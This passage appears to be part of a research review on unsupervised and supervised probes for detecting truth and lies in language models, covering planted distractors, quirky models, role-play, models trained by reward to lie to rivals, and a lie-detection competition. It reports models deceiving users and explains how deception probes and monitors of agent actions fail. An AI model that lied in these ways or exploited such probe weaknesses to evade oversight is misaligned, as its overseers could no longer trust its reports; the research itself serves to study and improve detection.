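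It isn't obvious how this can happen, because both completions in a pair end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same output, which the consistency loss penalizes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation. A model may represent a combination of two features separately from the features themselves. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise:

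| Added word | Value for "positive" completion | Value for "negative" completion | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | Positive |
| Shed | −1 | 1 | Negative |

A probe that reads this direction gives opposite outputs within every pair, so it is consistent and confident, and it classifies reviews by the added word. Subtracting the average of the "positive" completions doesn't prevent this, because their values already average zero. Truth has the same structure, since a completion is true when "positive" follows a favorable review or "negative" follows an unfavorable one. Excluding all such combinations of a completion and a review feature would therefore exclude truth as well.

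The added word didn't always keep the methods from finding the correct answer. When the task was to choose a text's topic from two options, the correct answer stood out more than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still found that answer. Contrast-consistent search found the correct answer with some seeds and the added word with others. The added word also had less effect on the fine-tuned version of T5 on the movie reviews.

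### Alice's opinions

The next experiment planted opinions, which are more common in real data than a stray "Banana". The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, whichever layer of Chinchilla the researchers used. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result with Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several with the fine-tuned T5.

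Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, which would produce the same answers as tracking her opinion. Researchers could separate the two explanations by expressing Alice's view in other words, such as "Alice loved it". The probes could also be detecting the model's prediction of the next word, because the prompt says that everyone copies Alice, which makes her word a likely continuation.

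A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her choosing the topics of three short texts. She was right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explained that she opposes capitalism and avoids the answer "Company". The researchers then tested the probes on new texts, half of them about companies. On the company texts, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate.

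Matching words can't explain this result, because Alice expresses no view on the new text. But each prompt ended with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", which is a statement about Alice, not the topic. If the text is about a company, the true completion is the one with the wrong topic. A probe that tracked whether the completed sentence was true would therefore also have given Alice's answers. The experiment shows that probes trained on identical data can track different variables, but it's less clear that the probes matching Alice's answers failed to track truth.

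### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the prompt without planting a feature. They asked whether proposed answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, were true. One version of the prompt added instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and another presented these as instructions to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, both versions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The pattern was less clear in the other two models.

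*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives figures for a similar test on Mistral-7B, using CommonClaim, another collection of true and false claims:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with every prompt, so the activations contained the information each time. The wording changed how easily a label-free method could find it. Someone without labels could see that the prompts led to different answers but not which prompt to trust.

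In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of contrast-consistent search and PCA. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues found this notable because only contrast-consistent search was designed around consistency, but PCA on contrast pairs implicitly rewards it too, which makes the agreement less surprising.

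Two methods can agree more often than their accuracy explains, which weakens agreement as evidence of truthfulness. In the "Banana" experiment, two methods that both followed the added word would agree on most reviews, although each would be right about the sentiment only half the time.

### Removing prominent features by clustering

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes removing distracting features before training the probe. For each contrast pair, the researchers average the activations of the two completions. This cancels features that are opposite in the two completions, including truth, and keeps those they share, such as the added word. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the researchers normalize the activations within each group, again treating the two completions separately.

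In the earlier table, every "positive" completion in the "Banana" group has the value 1 and every "negative" one has −1. Subtracting the group's averages turns them all into 0, so the probe can no longer use that direction. The values for truth still vary after the subtraction because each group contains both favorable and unfavorable reviews.

The following accuracies are for Mistral-7B on the movie reviews:

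| Method | Random words, usual normalization | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, usual normalization | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

A probe trained with labels scored 94% in the random-word test and 85% in the opinion test, so the method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons. It usually helped on five other models too, though less when the planted feature was an opinion, and it made results worse on Phi-2, one of the smaller models. It did not improve results in the prompt-wording test, which had no separate feature to remove. The researchers state that the method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

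They also couldn't reproduce the result with Alice's unstated opinion. None of their contrast-consistent probes followed her wrong answers about companies, even with the usual normalization, and PCA classified every company correctly. But Mistral-7B's own answers did follow her, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt included her bias. Here a label-free method did what it is meant to do and found the correct topic when the model's output did not give it. The researchers suspect that model size explains the difference from Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters and may represent Alice's bias more distinctly. If so, the problem could be worse in larger models.

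Canavan and colleagues later tried clustering on mathematics problems with a planted opinion and found no appreciable gain. The opinion was a number that changed from problem to problem, so these prompts may not fall into neat groups as the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts do.

### Features in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues wanted tests closer to the problems that label-free methods would face in practice. They also examined a wider range of methods. Some only prompted the model. One of these, bootstrapping, used the model's own labels as the examples in its next prompt. Others trained probes without labels. Easy-to-hard generalization trained a probe on labeled statements comparing two numbers, in the hope that it would work on harder questions. None of the methods let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

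In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B saw a problem from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, with one correct solution and one incorrect one. The task was to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the solutions at random and gave it one of three features:

| Planted feature | What the researchers changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
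|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra periods, question marks and exclamation points | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's answer did more damage because it was more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so their only evidence for the explanation is the results it is meant to explain. The professor's answer might also have changed the model's belief about which solution was right. A small model that can't write out its work will often be uncertain, and a professor's answer is normally good evidence. If the belief did change, a probe that followed the professor would be reading it correctly.

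Two further tests used features already in the data instead of planting one. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is accurate and whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning more closely than accuracy. The same was true when the prompt asked about accuracy, except for ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

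The other data set, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Only the wording of the question specifies which property a purely unsupervised method should find, and on both data sets that usually wasn't enough.

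### Unbalanced training sets

A company looking for rare flaws will have mostly sound programs to train on. Normalizing contrast pairs can make truth less prominent in such data. Canavan and colleagues expected normalization to remove all information about truth if the training claims were all correct or all incorrect.

On GSM8K, the results only half matched this expectation. Compared with training on a balanced set, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well or better when all of them were incorrect, which surprised the researchers. Reasoning from a method's design therefore didn't reliably predict when the method would fail.

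The researchers also used Ctrl-Z, a collection of command sequences from an AI agent working on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloads and runs dummy malware, finishing at the tenth command. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, while the test set always contained both safe and malicious sequences. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method that used it had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use the training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version, where a method using the balanced training set reached 0.75.

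Even these scores may partly reflect a feature other than malice. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank 58% of the safe sequences above every malicious one and leave the rest tied. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.79, even though it detected nothing harmful. The original experimenters introduced this feature unintentionally through the way they generated and filtered the commands, and a company's own records could easily contain something similar.

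### Questions without a definite answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. A good method would give these a score near the middle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics:

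relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(all scores),

where the two kinds of question count equally in the total. Suppose a method gives correct solutions a score of 2, incorrect ones −2, and political claims either 0.5 or −0.5. If both answers are equally common for each kind of question, the relative confidence is 2 / 2.125, or 94%. If the political claims also score 2 or −2, it is 50%.

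Every method without labels for these questions scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. When the average scores for mathematics and politics are equal, a figure below 60% means that the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. A company that set aside low-scoring answers would therefore keep many answers to political questions that have no correct answer.

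The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search largely learned to separate mathematics from politics. The researchers acknowledge that mixing such different questions is unrealistic and made this mistake easy. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping did well on the mathematics but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels were coherent because they followed a political outlook.

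### Combining probes by consensus

If the most prominent feature isn't truth, perhaps one of the next most prominent is. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading directions from PCA. Since each probe might have its labels reversed, they added them one at a time:

1. Use the next probe to label the training questions.
2. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble so far.
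3. If they agree on more than half the questions, add the probe's scores to the ensemble's. Otherwise, reverse the scores before adding them.

For example, a probe that agrees with the ensemble on 30% of questions will agree on 70% after the reversal. Without this step, probes that track the same feature in opposite directions would cancel each other out.

Only the ensembles of PCA directions favored factual accuracy over political leaning on LIAR when the prompt specified accuracy. They didn't help on Civil Comments. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that their scores varied equally, to stop a few from dominating the sum, but this made results worse on the problems with a professor's answer.

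The consensus rule has a weakness when the competing feature is unrelated to truth. Suppose the ensemble already tracks political leaning and the next probe tracks truth perfectly. Their labels will agree on about half the questions, so chance determines whether the rule adds the probe as it is (at 51% agreement, say) or reversed (at 49%). Several probes that track truth could therefore be added with opposite signs and cancel out. The rule works best when most of the probes are already related to the feature we want, and agreement among them can't establish that.

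### Using labels from easy questions

The other remedy uses easy questions, whose answers people know, to steer a method toward truth on hard ones. In the simplest version, researchers train one probe with both the consistency loss on the hard, unlabeled questions and an ordinary loss for wrong answers on the easy, labeled ones. The relative weights of the two losses determine how much the easy labels influence the probe.

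Researchers can also use easy labels to choose among candidates that an unsupervised method has already found. Canavan and colleagues took the same collections of random or PCA directions, measured each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, and gave it a weight proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1). Three probes with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 get weights of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The labels also resolve label-flip ambiguity because they show which class is true.

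The weighting is less decisive in a large collection of probes. If one probe has an AUROC of 0.9 and the other 127 are at 0.5, the good one gets only 30% of the total weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 gets almost none, although reversing its answers would raise its AUROC to 0.9.

The easy-to-hard probe's score of 0.87 on Ctrl-Z is the clearest success for easy labels, and it came from using those labels alone. No combination of easy labels and unsupervised methods worked reliably across the tests. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, for example, the PCA ensemble with easy-label weights ranked the mathematical solutions relatively poorly. The combined methods also remained overconfident about political claims, perhaps because comparisons of numbers include no questions without an answer.

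For the company with the suspect program, labels on easy programs could rule out a feature such as program length, if length doesn't predict flaws in those programs. But they couldn't rule out the engineers' likely verdict, because that verdict is correct on easy programs.

### Noticing a failure without labels

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failures by comparing answers with labels kept for testing. They also used labels to choose which of a purely unsupervised probe's classes to call "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on unmodified GSM8K problems. Someone without labels would have to make these choices another way and could get worse scores than those reported.

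A probe that has learned the wrong feature can still look normal on measures that don't use labels. In the "Banana" experiment, a probe that sorts reviews by the added word can have a low loss, give confident answers and agree with a PCA probe. Comparing probes trained from different seeds would reveal some failures. If half the seeds produced probes that followed "Banana" and the other half produced probes that followed something unrelated, two probes from different halves would disagree on about 50% of reviews. But when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, Chinchilla's probes no longer split in this way, so repeating the training would have made the method look reliable.

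Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the problems likely to arise in real use, but warn that success on their own data sets wouldn't rule out other problems. They also suggest that a rough classifier, such as the model's own answers, could help balance a training set before a method uses it. But if the rough classifier follows a prominent feature instead of truth, it will balance the set on that feature.

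The company could plant features in its own questions. It could add a sentence saying that a professor considers the program safe or flawed, chosen at random, and measure how often a probe's verdict agrees with the sentence. This requires no correct labels, because the company knows which sentence it added. It could also rewrite a program to look careless without changing what the program does. If the verdict changed, the probe would be responding to appearance. An unchanged verdict would suggest that the probe doesn't rely on appearance, but it could still be repeating a mistake that engineers make however the code looks.

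## Experiments with role-played and trained falsehood

Planting a feature tests whether something can distract a method from the truth, but the model's own answers may remain correct. Researchers can also train or instruct a model to give false answers to questions it can answer correctly. A probe that detects what the model has learned should then contradict those answers, while one that predicts the model's output should match them.

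### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the kind of "Alice" and "Bob" models used to test VINC-S. These models' errors for Bob follow a rule. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 21 + 34 = 55. The researchers trained each of eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

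They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either one. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that tracks the correct answer perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that tracks the model's output has an AUROC of 0.

Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90 on the training prompts, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts.

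To summarize the results, they calculated how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful reading each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89, so a probe that recovers 89% of the gap has an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

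| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 81% | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The last two methods need labels only to decide which class is "true", so they can also train on the hard questions and on Bob's prompts. Doing so made them much worse, and the share recovered fell to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for PCA. One possible reason is that the answer the model is about to give also satisfies the negation rule. That answer matches the truth in Alice's prompts, but the two can differ in a mixture of prompts, so the probe may find the model's answer instead of the truth.

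One advantage of the label-free methods was that if they were accurate on Alice's easy questions, they were usually accurate on Bob's hard ones too. A supervised probe on a late layer could do well on Alice's questions but follow Bob's answers on his. But the label-free methods were sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, the share recovered by contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to −1% when Mallen and colleagues used a variety of prompt templates instead of one. It rose back to 52% when they ended every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct.

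Probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts didn't switch to the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The models therefore seem to represent Bob's answers even when they aren't giving them. Several probes that had learned Bob's rule could agree with one another in either context.

Comparing probe outputs across layers can also reveal unusual behavior. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new outputs departed from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95 for the best probes. The method worked less well on datasets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it detected more than the name in the prompt. It flags answers that might be untrustworthy but does not determine the correct ones.

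These models are unusually easy to study because their training included the correct answers and the prompt states which character is answering. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead answer every question with one mechanism that, like the human simulator, departs from the truth only on questions people can't check. Such a model would have no equivalent of Alice's prompts on which to train a probe.

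### Playing Darwin

A model can also say false things because it is playing a character. Even if the character's opinions are coherent, that doesn't show whether the model has adopted them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this with 15 historical personas, 10 real people and 5 general types from particular periods. For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Since both sets are false, a probe that tracks modern truth should score both low, while a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should separate them.

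The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers evoked the character without naming them.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers given in character.
- Character training taught the model to prefer responses that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on the character's descriptions of themselves.

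For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Probe scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. The researchers also inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

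| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended claim when challenged | Reasoned from claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because it covers different claims. Its probe score is for false statements about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them.

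Fine-tuned models spoke convincingly as the characters, identifying themselves correctly in 98% of tests, but they gave up most of the characters' false beliefs when challenged. The same models defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have believed, so a general habit of backing down doesn't fully explain the result. Prompts and biographical examples changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's reading, whereas after character training both moved toward the character's false beliefs. Agreement between a model's answers and a probe can therefore increase because the model has become more committed to something false.

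The probe readings have several confounds. The characters' false beliefs rose only 0.05 after fine-tuning, to 0.43. Their starting score of about 0.38 was already well above that of the average false statement, perhaps because they sound plausible. The probe's direction for truth was almost unrelated to the direction that separated statements the characters would endorse from those they wouldn't. This counts against the probe simply predicting what the character would say, but it could still be responding to plausibility.

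The result also depends on the choice of probe. After character training, a newly trained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the probe from the original model did not. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, which supports the new probe's reading, but neither probe alone could have shown which reading was right.

### Two labels that are always equal

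Training a new probe can make a model's representations appear to have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt tells a model that a secret bit is 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for 0 and which for 1 changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a letter.

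| Secret bit | Speaker | True answer | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe on trials with allies, where the model is expected to be truthful, the labels can't establish whether the probe measures the true answer or the answer the task calls for. The two answers are identical on those trials, so training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other.

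On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the answer the task calls for must sum to one. Among all pairs of rival trials in which one secret bit is 1 and the other is 0, the AUROC for the truth is the share in which the probe scores the trial with a 1 higher. The labels are reversed for the answer the task calls for, so its AUROC is the share in which the probe scores the trial with a 0 higher. A tied pair counts half toward each share.

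Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial tested. Probes trained on ally trials and tested on held-out rival trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, over three training runs. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the task called for. The truth was still readable from the model's activations, since probes trained on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 for it on the same rival trials in all three runs.

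Adding rival trials works because the bit and the answer the task calls for differ on those trials. A probe that tracks the required answer gets them wrong, so training has to find something else. A linear probe can't recover the bit from the required answer and who is asking alone, because it would have to reverse the answer for rivals and leave it unchanged for allies, which a weighted sum can't do.

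Training on allies alone didn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models that lied consistently, the probes generally tracked truth at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, much as the probes of Mallen and colleagues sometimes followed Bob in later layers. The labels are equal, so either outcome is possible, and we can't predict from the labels which one will occur.

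### Perfect in validation, opposite on later trials

Validation on more ally trials can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu trained one probe on allies under a reference instruction and kept it fixed, and also trained a new probe on allies for each of the other 14 instructions.

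Under one instruction, the fixed probe and the new probe were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so they agreed on all of them. On the same rival trials, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the new probe 0.080. Their accuracy and agreement on the ally trials could not have shown that they would rank the rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

Across the 14 instructions, the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent effect of the wording came from retraining the probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, similarly found that the choice of prompts used to train deception probes explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance. They concluded that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions detect deceptive intent, which is different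 from whether a statement is false.

A fixed probe sometimes does worse than a retrained one. In a variant of the game where the model had to work out the bit, a probe carried over from the original game had an AUROC as low as 0.282, while probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting results for both would at least show that they differ.

Only cases in which the candidate targets disagree can show which one a probe follows. For the company with the suspect program, programs that its engineers judge correctly are like ally trials, because the engineers' verdict matches the truth. The company could ask a specialist to insert flaws into sound programs, then keep the programs whose flaws the other engineers miss. It would know that these programs are flawed, while the engineers would have judged them sound. A probe that detected the flaws would not be following the engineers' verdict,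 although it might still fail on flaws that no specialist knows how to make.

### How far the game supports the remedy

The most important limit of Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe with a perfect score may be detecting information carried forward from the prompt rather than a belief the model has formed. The result still refutes the conclusion that the information was gone, because a linear probe can recover the bit.

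The variant of the game in which the model has to infer the bit partly addresses this. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe trained on allies and rivals couldn't recover the inferred bit from Gemma-2-9B at or before layer 16, but reached 1.000 at deeper layers. It could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a comparison and not a word copied from the prompt. But in a repeat of this experiment the model lied on only 55% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore applies only to stated facts.

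The comparison also changed the amount of training data as well as the labels. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, compared with 350 for those trained on allies alone, and Jayabahu didn't test the two with equal amounts. More importantly, the remedy requires labeled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

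A probe can also recover information that the model isn't using. Adding the recovered direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. So a perfect AUROC isn't enough to show that a model holds a belief, if a belief should help determine behavior. Jayabahu didn't reproduce any of the probe failures that other researchers reported, so the experiment identifies a possible explanation for them but doesn't show how often it applies.

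### Separating truth from obedience and likelihood

Role-play creates a similar ambiguity if every false answer comes with a prompt that assigns a persona. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They note that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* placed its statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the model might not have made those statements itself. The role-playing study got similar results when it moved the statements to the model's part, but the model still hadn't written them.

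Most existing probes separated the assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones, but they could have done so by detecting the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They also built tests that each set truth against one other property. In the test of a persona's belief, for example, the prompt states that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so. In the test of obedience, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then offers the correct number in round brackets or a wrong number in square brackets.

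The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Persona's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

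All but one of the earlier probes ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that disobeyed them. The remaining probe ranked the answers exactly backward in the test of a persona's belief. A majority vote among these probes could therefore have favored the false answers, even though different research groups had designed the probes and trained them on different data.

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row. They trained it partly on questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer, so the true answer both violates the instructions and is unlikely. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on tests of those same conflicts are unsurprising. Its score after a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on these personas.

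A probe can pass tests that set truth against another property and still be confounded by something else. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three such tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so some other property must have distorted its scores.

Von Klinski and colleagues chose to define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. A probe that tracked the flat-earther's opinions would therefore fail their test, even if the model had fully adopted those opinions while playing that role. The definition suits a company that wants to protect users from falsehoods, but it doesn't establish that the assistant's belief is the model's only belief.

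### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

When a model falsely denies knowing something, its statement can be identical to an honest one. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which Llama 3.3 70B said it didn't know the answers to hazardous questions. In this dataset, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge identified lies with an AUROC of 0.916, because most honest replies made no such denial.

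A further test used only the replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Three probes based on the difference between deceptive and honest personas had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions. Another probe compared questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could answer, such as private details about real places. It reached 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, but barely beat the best random directions on Qwen and didn't beat them on Gemma. The lies and honest denials still concerned different questions, so even the successful results don't prove that the probe detected the model's knowledge.

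### The 2026 lie-detection competition

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) challenged teams to build lie detectors for models that had learned or been told to lie in various ways. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said without pressure. Teams competed in a black-box track, where they could only question the tested model and use a weaker model as a judge, and a white-box track, where they could also inspect the tested model's internals.

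EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, reported a mean AUROC of 0.926 for its black-box detector and 0.945 for its white-box detector on the validation data, so access to the model's internals added little. After the competition, the group tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one. Al Zami and colleagues report that, on the final test data, the winner of the white-box track asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

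The definition of a lie led to some odd cases. In one transcript EleutherAI describes, a model correctly placed Ankara in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then placed the city in Luxembourg. This counted as a lie even though the model had told the user the answer would be deceptive. Fine-tuning can cause a different problem by changing the belief that a lie is supposed to contradict. Al Zami and colleagues cite research showing that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are denying, so a probe that detected no lie in such a case might be right.

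EleutherAI also found that a judge can detect some lies even when the suspect's reply contains no evidence. The researchers selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same statement that the model didn't know the answer. Three other models identified the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether a judge could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

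The two models knew many of the same things, so the judge could use its own knowledge as a guide to the suspect's. If one didn't know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% for questions in general. This overlap helps a judge detect lies but makes its agreement less useful as evidence of truth. If both models had wrongly learned that a flawed program was safe, the judge could correctly conclude that the suspect wasn't lying and still repeat the suspect's mistake.

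## Measurements of shared errors across prompts, modalities and models

In the lie-detection tests, two models that knew many of the same things also tended to fail on the same trivia questions. Researchers who have the correct answers can measure such shared errors directly, and have done so across repeated answers from one model, different ways of asking it the same question, and separate models.

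### Repeated answers from one model

The easiest way to get several answers is to sample one model repeatedly, since its output is partly random. Majority voting takes the most common answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary in meaning. It groups answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*. Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, while ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 1 bit.

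Majority voting favors the answer that the model already gives most often. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples and another in 40%. A majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time on the first question and 21% of the time on the second, so average accuracy is 50% with or without voting. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, voting changes nothing, and the entropy of its answers is 0, the same as if it were always correct.

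Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) measured how often this makes error detection fail. They took a model's default answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the default answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions on science and trivia. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

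| Method | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample, because these errors get the lowest possible entropy score. If 80% of correct answers are also identical in every sample, they tie with the errors, while the other 20% score higher and are wrongly ranked as more likely to be errors. The AUROC is then 0.40.

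Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Sampling can't detect repeated errors, so the share of errors it misses grew with model size.

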